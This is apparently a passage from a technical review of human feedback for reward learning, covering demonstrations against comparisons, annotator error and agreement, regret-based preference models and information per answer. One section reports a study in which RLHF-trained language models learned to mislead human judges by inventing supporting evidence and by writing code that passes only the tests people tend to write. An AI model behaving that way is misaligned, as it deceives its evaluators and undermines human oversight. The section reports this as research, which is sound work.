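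Koppol and colleagues suggest that longer questions gave people more opportunities to respond to the circle, which may have affected their reaction times. They also say that unknown factors may affect how hard a task feels. In the game, people who were flying may have reacted slowly because their eyes and fingers were busy, while someone watching a video can glance at the circle at any time. The reaction times are therefore weak evidence about how much thought each type of question takes. The response times and ratings are easier to interpret, and neither shows an advantage for comparing over demonstrating.

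#### How far the result extends

Comparing may have taken longer partly because people had to watch two videos, whereas acting took only one flight. Viewing still takes up people's time, but shorter clips would reduce it.

The bigger limitation is that the actions were easy. Koppol and colleagues deliberately chose simple examples of each type, and most people can press four keys or name an animal. The study did not test actions that people can't physically perform, such as controlling every joint of a walking robot. It also did not test experts, who may find acting, judging or both easier.

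A confident answer is not necessarily a good one. A novice may feel sure about a flight that would teach a robot bad habits, or hesitate between two videos and still choose correctly. The researchers did not train a system on the answers, so the study does not show which type is more useful to a learner. The poor result for marking also does not mean that corrections are hard to give. Koppol and colleagues put the two in the same category, but their participants only pointed to good parts and never supplied a better version.

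### Comparing against guiding a robot arm

Acting takes more effort when people have to move something heavy. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had people teach a robot arm to carry a mug across a cluttered table by guiding the arm by hand. The mug had to stay upright, close to the table, and away from both a laptop and a person. Few people can attend to all four requirements at once, so a set of demonstrations tends to neglect at least one.

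The robot's software looks for the neglected quality in the variation between demonstrations. The person was probably controlling the arm's distance from the laptop if it stays about the same each time, but probably not if it varies widely. The robot then names the neglected quality and asks for more demonstrations that take it into account.

Twelve people tested this on a real robot arm. They gave three demonstrations of each of two tasks under each of three conditions. Each demonstration took about 15 to 17 seconds. Their average workload on the NASA-TLX was 28.1 without guidance and 25.6 when the robot named the neglected quality, but the difference was not significant. The researchers point out that people had to move the same arm through the same motion with or without guidance.

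In a follow-up paper, *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the same team replaced the extra demonstrations with comparisons. The reward is a weighted sum of measurable qualities, such as the distance to the laptop, and the robot has to learn the weights. Its procedure has four steps:

1. The robot forms a belief about the weights from the original demonstrations.
2. It keeps that belief for qualities that the demonstrations covered well, discards it for neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant objects have weights near zero.
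3. It picks the two paths whose comparison should reduce its remaining uncertainty the most. These usually differ in the neglected quality.
4. In some conditions, it also tells the person which quality it is unsure about and asks them to focus on that.

Merker and colleagues tested this on a new group of 12 people. The four conditions covered every combination of using or skipping step 2 and step 4. In each condition, participants did two tasks and made ten comparisons per task. All participants started from the same simulated demonstrations, so they only had to compare paths. They watched the paths side by side in simulation, because having a real arm perform arbitrary paths would be unsafe.

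Correcting the belief and giving an explanation each led to a better learned reward, and the two together worked best. Only the explanation reduced effort, with average workload at about 17 with it and about 25 without it. People also said explained comparisons were easier to answer, though they did not significantly prefer them. One participant was unsure how much weight to give the named quality, and another liked deciding for themselves how to balance the qualities.

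In simulations where the demonstrations had neglected only one quality, explained comparisons improved the robot's behaviour at first and then made it worse. A person who considers only the distance to the laptop gives no information about how to weigh that distance against keeping the mug upright.

The researchers then set the workload of explained comparisons against that of the earlier group, who had guided the arm after an explanation:

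| NASA-TLX score | Comparing | Guiding the arm | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | 3.8 | 31.7 | 0.002 |
| Overall workload | 17.4 | 24.2 | 0.205 |
| Workload without physical demand | 20.1 | 22.7 | 0.658 |

Comparing clearly saved physical effort, and this saving accounts for about two-thirds of the gap in overall workload. The remaining difference is small and could easily be due to chance. Merker and colleagues fairly say only that they found no evidence that comparing increased mental workload. The study is too small to show that comparing and guiding the arm are equally demanding mentally. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the last row runs from about 9 points in favour of guiding the arm to about 15 points in favour of comparing.

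Another weakness is the use of a separate, earlier group, because without random assignment the people who guided the arm and those who compared may have differed from the start. Those who compared were younger (24 on average, against 28), worked with a simulation instead of a real machine, and answered ten questions per task, while the others gave three demonstrations. The result for physical demand probably holds, since clicking a button is lighter work than moving a robot arm. The result for mental demand is much less certain. Without an explanation, comparisons averaged about 25 overall, no lower than the 24.2 for guiding the arm with an explanation.

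### Many comparisons against one description

Physical effort matters most to people who have little of it to spare. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, studied 10 adults with partial or complete paralysis, who might use a robot to fetch things in the kitchen. The researchers wanted to know how fast the robot should move, how often it should announce what it is doing, and how close it should come. Participants watched videos of the robot and gave their preferences in three ways:

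- On a questionnaire, they chose the level of each setting for seven situations. This took 4 minutes and 10 seconds on average.
- In open feedback, they described what they wanted by speech or text, using 73 words on average. This took 6 minutes and 16 seconds.
- In pairwise comparison, they chose between two sets of settings at a time. Covering every pair required 153 comparisons, and the researchers stopped people after 30 minutes.

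Participants completed about 41 comparisons before time ran out, or one every 44 seconds. At that rate, the full set would have taken nearly two hours. Participants rated comparing as more burdensome than open feedback on all six parts of the NASA-TLX, but Shankar and colleagues do not report significance tests for these ratings. One participant who had just finished the comparisons was so tired that it affected their ratings for open feedback too.

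The study shows that an exhaustive set of comparisons can be burdensome, but it does not show that a single comparison is hard. A system that chose its questions well would need far fewer than 153 comparisons, although the researchers argue that even that smaller number would be too many for their participants. Nobody finished the comparisons, so the researchers could not check whether they would have led to better settings.

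Nobody gave a demonstration in this study, but the questionnaire comes fairly close to action-based feedback because people named the setting they wanted in each situation. It was the fastest of the three methods. As with the steering wheel with 32 settings, someone who already knows the right setting can name it.

The faster form of feedback is not always the more convenient one. Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, asked 10 people to teach a robot arm to pick up a spoon without passing over a pan. In one version, people watched two clips and chose the better one. In the other, they watched one clip and typed a remark such as "move farther from the stove". Such a remark is closer to a correction than a comparison because it specifies what the robot should change.

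Yang and colleagues found that remarks took 11.3 per cent less time per question than comparisons, including the time spent typing. Nine of the 10 people were satisfied with the time efficiency of remarks, and only one with that of comparisons. But eight found comparing convenient, against six for typing. People apparently value not having to think of something to say, even when comparing takes longer. The time for remarks also varied more, perhaps because a remark comes to mind immediately for some clips and slowly for others.

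### Pairs that are hard to tell apart

A comparison can be quick or nearly impossible, depending on which two behaviours the person sees. *DAPPER* (2025), a study of how robots can learn skills from fewer comparisons, tested how well people tell similar behaviours apart. People said they could not distinguish about 60 per cent of the most similar pairs, but they could distinguish every pair once the difference passed a certain size. When they did make a choice, they were right more than 80 per cent of the time at every level of similarity.

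The pairs of clips that would help a learner most are often hard for people to compare. A common way to choose pairs is to train several reward models and look for pairs on which they disagree. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) reports that such pairs often look identical to people. The researchers let people skip them and mixed in more pairs chosen at random. Skipping saves effort and avoids a noisy answer, but the person has already spent time watching both clips.

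A system can ease this conflict through its choice of questions. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) recommends choosing the question from which the robot should learn the most about the person's reward, after allowing for uncertainty in the person's answer. The method tends to avoid pairs that would make the person guess, because a guess carries little information. *Asking Smarter Questions* uses the same principle for its comparisons.

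Another approach is to let people decide which pair to judge. Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Comparisons*, propose what they call a *distinguishability query*. The person sees two pairs of behaviours, says which pair is easier to tell apart, and then chooses the better behaviour in that pair only. The learner gets an ordinary comparison and also a hint about how strong the preference is. If A and B are easier to tell apart than C and D, then the difference in their scores is probably larger:

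$$|r(A) - r(B)| > |r(C) - r(D)|.$$

For example, a doctor might see two drafts about dizziness that differ only in tone, and two about chest pain, only one of which mentions calling an ambulance. Asked to choose which pair to compare, she would pick the chest-pain pair and answer immediately. Feng and colleagues expect this kind of question to reduce cognitive load, and report faster learning on simulated robot tasks. The person can skip the harder comparison, but has to look at four behaviours instead of two. Whether this saves effort overall probably depends on their length. Four one-second clips are quick to watch, but reading four long answers could take longer than making the hard choice.

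### Which tasks favour comparing

In these experiments, the difficulty of carrying out an action best predicted how much effort comparing saved. Comparing took much less physical effort than moving a robot arm but had no clear advantage over pressing four keys or typing a word. Effort also depends on how people give actions. Islam, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning*, had people defend a simulated airport with a team of five drones. They reported less mental demand and time pressure when they corrected trained drones than when they controlled all the drones themselves. Comparing might therefore look much easier than full control but only slightly easier than an occasional correction. Corrections save less effort when the system is poor, because a person has to correct it constantly.

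Comparing takes more effort when the options are long, especially when both contain claims that need checking. For *WebGPT* (2021), a language model that answers questions with the help of a web browser, people compared pairs of answers by a fixed procedure. They checked that the question made sense, then read an answer with its references and rated how trustworthy each reference was, before comparing that answer with the other one. A count of clicks would badly underestimate this work. Writing such an answer also takes research, so it is not necessarily easier than comparing two.

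The order can also reverse when people already know the answer. The participants with paralysis could set the robot's speed directly because they knew what they wanted and the questionnaire gave them a simple way to express it. Comparing is more useful when people recognise what they like only when they see it, or when they have no words or controls for it. For example, someone may be unable to say how a robot should hold a cup but can notice that one grip looks careless.

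These experiments leave a large gap for language models, because participants typed single words or short remarks and none wrote a full answer to a difficult question.

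## Errors and disagreement in comparisons and demonstrations

Feedback that is easy to give can still be wrong, and people make different mistakes when they demonstrate a task than when they compare options. Random errors partly cancel out as a team collects more data, but systematic errors remain, and the system learns them more firmly.

### What goes wrong in demonstrations

Poor controls can spoil a demonstration even when the person knows what to do. In the driving simulator for *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018), the steering was at first too sensitive and the brake not sensitive enough. One pilot participant recognised a replay of their own driving because the car had stopped too early at an intersection. The researchers adjusted the controls and smoothed the recorded paths, but people with a year or less of driving experience still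 could not use the simulator properly.

Demonstrations can be worse with robots. In *Learning from Human Feedback*, a lecture on robot learning, Bıyık notes that a robot with many joints is hard to steer by remote control, and that people choose poor actions in risky situations. People also overlook requirements, as in Merker and colleagues' mug-carrying task.

Competent demonstrators also differ from one another. Basu and colleagues created an aggressive and a defensive car for comparison. In one task, the distances participants kept from the car ahead covered a wider range than the distances kept by those two cars.

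#### Drivers who want a more cautious car

Even a skilled, attentive demonstrator may not want the system to copy them. Basu and colleagues tested this with 15 students. In the first session, each student drove a 9.6-mile simulated route. In a later session, they rode as passengers through some of the same situations, with new scenery, in cars that drove in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own. Without knowing that one of the styles was theirs, they rated each for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving.

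The researchers scored how defensive each driving style was from measurements such as the gap to the car ahead and the speed in a turn. On average, people preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own. They also tended to prefer the style they believed was theirs (a correlation of 0.86), but on each task between 46 and 67 per cent failed to identify their own driving. One participant watched a replay of their own lane change and said the car had left more room than they would have.

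The study is small, and its simulator did not move, which may have made speeds feel lower. The difference was significant in only two of the four tasks. In another task, several participants had driven more cautiously than the defensive car, and participants on average preferred a more aggressive style than their own. So the result does not support making every car more cautious than its owner. A later simulator study, *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), supports the broader point, since most subjects preferred a passive style that adapted to traffic and only some preferred their own.

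A good argument for preference-based feedback in driving is that a passenger can say which of two rides was better, but may be unable to demonstrate the better one or even notice that their own driving differs from it.

### Why copying keeps these faults

A policy trained by behavioural cloning reaches its lowest loss when it gives each action the same probability as the demonstrators did in that state. If three drivers in ten cut in too closely when they change lanes, a perfect clone does so in 30 per cent of its lane changes. More demonstrations make the policy copy the drivers more exactly, including their faults.

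A policy that outputs a single average action smooths out random jitter in the steering, because errors to the left and right cancel. But averaging can combine two good demonstrations into a bad action. If half the operators steer a robot 10 degrees left around a box and the other half steer 10 degrees right, the average action drives it straight into the box.

Some methods infer a reward from demonstrations instead of copying the actions. They usually assume that people aim for high reward but make random errors, so an occasional slip has little influence, but a consistent habit looks like a preference. Given Basu and colleagues' recordings, such a method would infer that a driver who always follows closely prefers short gaps, although the same person might prefer longer ones as a passenger.

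### Guesses and contradictions in comparisons

When two options are almost equally good, people's choices are close to random. This is fairly harmless, because an even split produces equal scores under the Bradley-Terry model. It becomes a problem when a team collects only one answer per pair, since a guess is then recorded the same way as a firm judgement.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how firmly people hold their judgements. Fifty online workers chose the better of two AI responses and then explained each choice. On four trials per person, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Workers did not object in 91 per cent of these trials, and their explanations were as long as usual. One worker had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer to the planet Venus. When the page instead presented the other answer, which described Lucifer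 itself as a planet, the worker praised it as specific and accurate.

The experiment is evidence that a fluent explanation does not confirm a label, but it does not show that 91 per cent of the original choices were arbitrary. Someone may choose carefully and then skim the next page, or notice the swap and say nothing, and some explanations did match the response the person had originally chosen. The experiment also suggests that many choices are weakly held. In Wu's training runs, wrong labels on close pairs did more damage than wrong labels on clear ones.

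Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched two public datasets for annotators who contradicted themselves. One annotator scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a standard greeting, three times, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another rated the harm of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 in one wording and 0 in another. When two requests differed only in wording, the two ratings were more than 30 points apart in 16.7 per cent of pairs.

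In Shah and colleagues' experiments, people made fewer errors when they compared items than when they scored them. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) found a similar advantage among experts who judged aesthetic quality. Each expert's ranking correlated with the group's at between 0.78 and 0.92 when they compared, and between 0.71 and 0.87 when they scored. The experts still had personal habits when comparing, as some never declared a tie while one did so in about a quarter of pairs.

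### How often judges agree

Since people can agree by chance, researchers often report *kappa*, which corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and a kappa of 1 means agreement is perfect.

In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) had five experts rank AI-written research reports on scientific questions in sets of three, with ties allowed. Each set took 45 to 50 minutes, and the experts agreed 55 per cent of the time. Hwang and colleagues also collected agreement rates from other benchmarks in which experts compared reports, including OpenScholar, DeepResearch Bench and ResearchQA.

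For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected more than 5,000 pairs. They recruited 16 people with at least a master's degree, and at least three of them judged each pair. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three annotators labeled 100 pairs under a protocol that specified four criteria.

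| Source | Judges and task | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues | 5 experts, three reports at a time, ties allowed | 55% |
| OpenScholar | Experts, reports from 3 systems | 68% |
| DeepResearch Bench | Experts, reports from 4 systems | 68.4% |
| ResearchQA | Experts, reports from 3 systems | 84% |
| *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* | 3 annotators, four criteria | 70% unanimous (kappa 0.71) |

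The rates are not directly comparable. Allowing ties gives experts another way to disagree, so 55 per cent is further above chance than it would be for a forced choice. Agreement also depends on which pairs the experts compare. Lv and colleagues removed weak reports before the experts saw them, because a learner gains little from pairs with an obvious winner. Experts probably agree less often on the closer pairs that remain. DeepResearchGym, another benchmark in Hwang and colleagues' survey, reports a kappa of 0.87, so experts can agree closely on some sets of reports.

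Agreement can also be low for ordinary conversations. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's public set of comparisons between assistant replies. Wu's online workers matched its existing labels only 56.1 per cent of the time, and Anthropic's own researchers had matched the company's annotators 63 per cent of the time.

Agreement also depends on which quality is being judged. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 emotional-support replies. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.80 on how much a reply soothed the person but only 0.40 on how much it endorsed what the person said.

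#### Disagreement that is not error

Two careful doctors may choose different replies to the dizzy patient because one values reassurance and the other wants every possible cause listed. Ghafouri and colleagues note that annotators may also interpret the question differently. "Helpful" can mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another. Each may answer consistently, so checking their answers for contradictions would not reveal the difference.

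A single person can face the same conflict. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) consider a judge who must choose between a faster drive and a safer one. They argue that "incomparable" is an informative answer because it shows where two goals conflict. Most methods discard this answer or never offer it. If people have to choose and split evenly, the Bradley-Terry model gives the two drives equal scores, as it would if they were identical.

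### Length, confidence and persuasive errors

People who judge answers quickly often rely on signs of quality instead of quality itself. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two common results: longer answers look more helpful, and people prefer fluent answers even when they are wrong. A preference for length is not always a mistake, since a longer reply to the dizzy patient may contain advice she needs. It becomes a bias when people would choose the longer reply even if the extra sentences added nothing.

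Training turns such a bias into a target. A reward model learns that length or confidence tends to win, and the policy then learns to supply more of it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the effect on human judges. They trained small language models on two tasks:

- The first model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each one.
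- The second wrote programs. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

Both tasks had known correct answers. For the questions, the researchers used two reward models. One learned from Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two models, and the other from people's judgements of similar question-answering arguments. The programming reward checked whether a program passed the two easiest tests, because the students had mostly relied on simple tests in a pilot study.

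| Training reward | Rise in human approval | Judges' error rate before | Judges' error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Questions, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models' accuracy barely changed, so the extra approval went mostly to wrong answers. With the task-specific reward, people judged the answers less accurately than if they had guessed at random. The first model had learned to choose or invent supporting evidence. The second wrote less readable programs that passed the tests people tended to write but failed others.

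The evaluators judged one output at a time, so the experiment does not show how well they would have judged two side by side. When two answers conflict, the judge at least knows that one is wrong. Time pressure also mattered, since the correct answers to the reading questions came from people who had no time limit. The models were small by current standards, and a stronger one might produce more correct answers or more convincing arguments for wrong ones.

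Work from 2026 makes two easy fixes, asking judges for reasons and giving them more time, look less promising. Workers in Wu's study readily defended answers they had rejected, so asking for reasons may not expose errors. Hwang and colleagues gave experts far more than three minutes, but the experts still often disagreed about which report was best.

### A correct answer that the learner misreads

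A comparison can mislead the learner even when the person makes no mistake. Most reward models for robots assume that people prefer the clip with the higher *partial return*, the sum of the rewards collected during the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people instead tend to judge how good the decisions were. They measure this by *regret*, the amount by which a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour:

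$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(\text{end})\Big).$$

V* is the maximum reward still obtainable from a given state. The person prefers the clip with less regret, and a logistic function turns the difference in regret into the probability of that preference, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for entering a square with a coin, and gains 50 for reaching its destination. It starts five moves away, so the best possible total is 50 − 5 = 45. In clip A, the van makes two moves away from the destination and picks up a coin on the second. In clip B, it makes two moves towards the destination.

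| | Clip A: away, with a coin | Clip B: towards the destination |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 + 1 = −1 | −2 |
| Best total from the end of the clip | 50 − 7 = 43 | 50 − 3 = 47 |
| Regret | 45 − (−1 + 43) = 3 | 45 − (−2 + 47) = 0 |

The partial-return reading predicts that a person will choose A with a probability of 73 per cent, while the regret reading predicts B with a probability of 95 per cent. Most people would probably pick B, since A drives the wrong way. A learner that assumes partial return must then fit a preference for a return of −2 over one of −1, and the simplest way to do so is to infer that coins have negative reward.

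The formula above holds when each action has only one possible result. When results depend on chance, Knox and colleagues add up how much worse each action was, in expectation, than the best one available, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a bad choice even if the ticket wins.

In a test of the two readings on 1,812 choices by 50 people who had learned the rules of a similar delivery game, regret predicted the choices better than partial return. Its average loss was 0.57, against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. The regret model typically gave the option a person chose a probability of about 57 per cent, and the partial-return model about 54 per cent. The improvement is modest, and neither model explains most of the variation. With enough of the human data, reward models based on either reading produced near-optimal driving.

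*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes a learner that assumes people judge by partial return when they actually judge by regret. The learner obtains the *advantage* of each action, which measures how much worse that action is than the best one, and treats this number as a reward.

The two readings agree when outcomes are certain and both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the task. The choice between them also makes little difference for most language models, because training usually treats a whole answer as a single step. The problem is more likely to affect robots, and language models that work through many steps, when people judge only part of the work.

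### Which remedies fix which faults

Collecting more data reduces the effect of errors that are independent and unbiased. To correct other errors, a team has to change the question, the judges or the model of how people answer.

| Fault | Does more of the same data remove it? | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips and steering jitter | Mostly, if the learner averages | Smoothing, more demonstrations |
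| A driver's usual style | No | Asking which ride they prefer |
| A requirement the demonstrator neglected | No | Naming it before they try again |
| Guesses between similar options | Yes | Repeated labels, an option to skip |
| Different values or readings of the question | No | Clearer criteria, separate models for groups |
| A shared taste for length or confidence | No | More time, fact-checking, controls for length |
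| Preferences based on regret, read as partial return | No | A regret model, or training for annotators |

Repeated labels are the simplest remedy. Lv and colleagues decided each pair by majority vote among at least three experts. If each expert had an 80 per cent chance of picking the better report and made errors independently, a majority vote among three would be right about 90 per cent of the time, a large gain for three times the labour. But if 60 per cent of people fall for a confident wrong answer, most of a group of three will choose it 65 per cent of the time, and most of a group of a hundred almost always.

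Averaging labels over many pairs can also answer a broader question than any one label can, such as which system is better. Hwang and colleagues conclude that overall preferences are best suited to ranking whole systems and are much less reliable for assessing individual reports. This is a problem for reward models, which have to score individual answers.

*Filtering* removes people or answers that look unreliable. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), OpenAI used agreement to select annotators for InstructGPT. Anthropic did not do this in its early work, and chose people mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations. Selecting for agreement produces cleaner labels but can exclude people with legitimate minority views.

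Ghafouri and colleagues instead filtered annotators by how much they contradicted themselves, which does not penalise unusual opinions. The less consistent half rated content as 13 points less harmful on average, on a 100-point scale. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts, so their influence had not averaged out. Part of this may be an effect of the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers have not tested whether filtering improves the reward model. Personal characteristics barely predicted who would be inconsistent, so a team would have to repeat some questions to find out.

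Explanations and training can help people answer the question the learner assumes they are answering. Clear criteria may partly explain the high agreement in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, although people can agree on criteria that leave out something important. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people to compare clips by either partial return or regret. Each group's choices moved closer to the rule it had learned. When people switched to a different game, the partial-return training still had an effect but the regret training did not. The researchers suspect fatigue, since regret is harder to work out. Rewording the question was cheaper but helped only in some cases.

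*Choosing experts* helps most when non-experts would miss a fault, such as a wrong dose in a well-written reply. Hwang and colleagues found that the depth of experts' knowledge affected their assessments, so a general qualification in the field may not be enough. Experts still have their own tastes, and a specialist who demonstrates a task can pass on bad habits as well as good ones.

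## What a single answer tells the learner

Even a correct answer tells a learner little if the question allowed only two replies. Information theory measures the information in an answer in *bits*. A fair coin toss yields one bit, and picking one of eight equally likely options yields three, because three tosses have eight possible results. Naming one of A actions therefore yields up to log₂ A bits. A comparison yields at most one bit, which is why robots can need a very large number of comparisons, according to *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020).

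### One label or eight comparisons

Suppose an operator is teaching a robot arm which of eight compass directions to move in, and all eight are equally likely to be right. An operator who never errs conveys three bits by naming the direction. Mistakes reduce this. Researchers who build brain-computer interfaces, which let people select letters through brain activity, have a formula for the loss. If there are N options, the person picks the right one with probability P, and errors fall evenly on the others, then each selection carries

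$$B = \log_2 N + P\log_2 P + (1-P)\log_2\frac{1-P}{N-1}$$

bits, as *An Efficient Frequency Recognition Method Based on Likelihood Ratio Test* sets out. For a label that is right 75 per cent of the time, this gives 3 − 0.31 − 1.20 = 1.49 bits. For a comparison that is right 75 per cent of the time, N is 2 and the result is at most 1 − 0.31 − 0.50 = 0.19 bits. So it takes about eight comparisons to match one label. The gap is this large because someone who guesses gets half of all comparisons right but only one label in eight.

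Operators may well be more accurate when comparing than when naming a direction. If comparisons are right 90 per cent of the time, each carries 0.53 bits, and about three carry as much information as the label. On a harder task, where the operator names the right direction slightly less than half the time, one label carries about as much information as one such comparison.

The amount of information in a label also depends on the assumption about errors. If the operator's mistakes always land on one of the two directions next to the correct one, a label carries 1.94 bits, because even a wrong label is close to the correct direction.

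Rankings and written answers can carry more information. When a labeller ranks nine answers, as some did for InstructGPT, the ranking contains 36 comparisons but at most 18.5 bits, because many of the comparisons follow from others. A reply of 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 could carry about 3,100 bits. In practice it carries far less, since most words are predictable. A token the model already gave a 90 per cent chance adds only 0.15 bits. Bits also don't measure importance, so the doctor's choice between "tablets" and "pills" can carry as much information as her decision whether to recommend a blood-pressure check.

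### Information per minute

An employer pays for time, so the time each answer takes matters as well as the number of bits it provides. The table gives bits per minute for the eight-direction task at three answering times.

| Type of answer | 20 seconds each | 10 seconds each | 5 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label, 75% right | 4.5 | 8.9 | 17.8 |
| Comparison, 75% right | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| Comparison, 90% right | 1.6 | 3.2 | 6.4 |

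If a label takes 20 seconds, comparisons that are right 90 per cent of the time convey more information per minute only if each takes less than about 7 seconds. At 75 per cent accuracy, the limit is 2.5 seconds. In Koppol and colleagues' lander game, comparing two videos took longer than flying and probably also conveyed less information. Where people cannot supply the action at all, as with a many-jointed robot, labels convey nothing, so any comparison is more informative.

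A higher rate in bits per minute does not guarantee a better result. *Evaluating True BCI Communication Rate through Mutual Information and Language Models* describes two people who type the same text and correct all their errors. The slower typist can have the higher rate because the formula counts selections that only repair mistakes.

### Why the best of eight takes seven comparisons

Three bits are enough to identify one of eight directions, but finding the best one takes seven error-free comparisons because each comparison eliminates only one direction.

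The extra answers contain information about something else. Suppose all orderings of the directions are equally likely, and the operator starts by comparing north with north-east. The result is as unpredictable as a coin toss, so it carries a full bit. But in six cases out of eight the best direction is neither of these, and then the answer only says which of two losers is better. On average, a quarter of a bit concerns the best direction. The share grows as a knockout tournament goes on:

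| Round | Comparisons | Bits about the best direction, per comparison | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Second | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Final | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The seven answers carry seven bits in total, three that identify the best direction and four that describe the order among the others. Three comparisons would be enough only if the directions were structured in a helpful way, like the steering wheel settings, which get steadily worse the further they are from the best one.

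Eight noisy comparisons per label is therefore an optimistic estimate for a learner that needs only the best action. If the operator is right 75 per cent of the time, a first-round comparison gives only 0.05 bits of information about which direction is best. The ranking of the other directions is still useful to a learner that must learn the reward, for example because the best direction may later be blocked.

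### Answers as evidence about the reward

To learn a reward from an answer, a system needs a rule that connects the two. Jeon and colleagues' rule, *reward-rational choice*, treats every answer as a choice from a set of options. It multiplies each option's reward by a coefficient β for how reliably people choose. A person with a β of zero picks at random, and one with a very high β almost always picks the best option. The learner starts with a belief about which rewards are likely and multiplies the probability of each possible reward r by the probability of the answer under r. This favors rewards that make the answer likely. The same rule covers demonstrations and comparisons, so a learner can combine them by multiplying their probabilities.

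If people never err, the probabilities become hard constraints. Choosing A over B means that r(A) ≥ r(B), and demonstrating D means that r(D) ≥ r(ξ) for every other trajectory ξ. On a grid with four moves available at each step, there are about a million ways to make ten moves, so one demonstration is equivalent to roughly a million comparisons. Many of these comparisons are redundant, though, and some may be wrong if the person had fewer options than the learner assumes.

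### Rewards that no amount of data can separate

Some uncertainty remains however many answers the learner gets, because two different rewards can lead people to answer every question in the same way. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which rewards cannot be told apart using each kind of data, assuming unlimited data and people who behave exactly as the learner expects.

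One way to change a reward without changing the best behaviour is *potential shaping*. It assigns a number Φ(s) to each state, pays that number when the system enters the state and charges it when the system leaves:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

R' adds an amount to R when the system enters a state and subtracts it when the system leaves. The discount rate γ is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Along a whole trajectory, these additions and subtractions cancel except for the subtraction at the start, so the best action in every state stays the same. An expert would therefore act identically under R and R', and a learner cannot distinguish them from demonstrations. It can distinguish them from comparisons of short clips, because a clip may end before the amount added for its last state has been subtracted.

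Demonstrations also cannot show how an action's reward divides among its possible results. If a gripper drops half the processors it picks up, a reward of 10 for holding on and 0 for dropping averages 5 per attempt, and so does the reverse. An expert who cannot influence the result behaves the same way under both rewards. A single comparison between a successful grip and a dropped processor would show which reward is correct. This matters once the robot has a gripper it can control, because the wrong reward would train it to drop every processor. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward with this ambiguity can take any value wherever actions have different results in the new environment.

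Leaving aside situations that can never arise, their results are roughly as follows:

| Data | What the learner still cannot determine |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations by a perfect expert | Almost anything beyond which actions are best in the states the expert visits |
| Demonstrations by an expert who makes worse errors less often | Potential shaping, and how an action's average reward divides among its results |
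| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with the same Φ for all starting states |
| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Nothing |
| Error-free comparisons of clips | The scale of the rewards, and in some environments the relative size of the gaps between them |

A learner can infer more from noisy comparisons than from error-free ones. If people sometimes err, the share of times they pick the better option shows how much better it is, whereas people who never err pick it every time, however small the gap. In practice, this requires many answers about each pair and errors of exactly the assumed form. The learner also has to know β, which measures how reliably people choose, because doubling every reward affects their choices in the same way as doubling β.

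Comparisons can fail to identify the best policy if they don't show how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose one delivery route always earns 10 points, and another earns 30 half the time and nothing otherwise. The risky route averages 15, so it is better. If it earned only 15 when it succeeded, it would average 7.5, and the safe route would be better. Error-free comparisons of finished trips would be the same in both cases, because a successful risky trip beats a safe trip, and a safe trip beats a failed risky one. A demonstration by an expert would show which route to take. People could also compare the two routes as gambles, before knowing how a trip turns out.

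In a fixed environment, all the other kinds of data in the table are enough to find the best policy, despite the remaining ambiguity.

### When comparisons rule out more rewards

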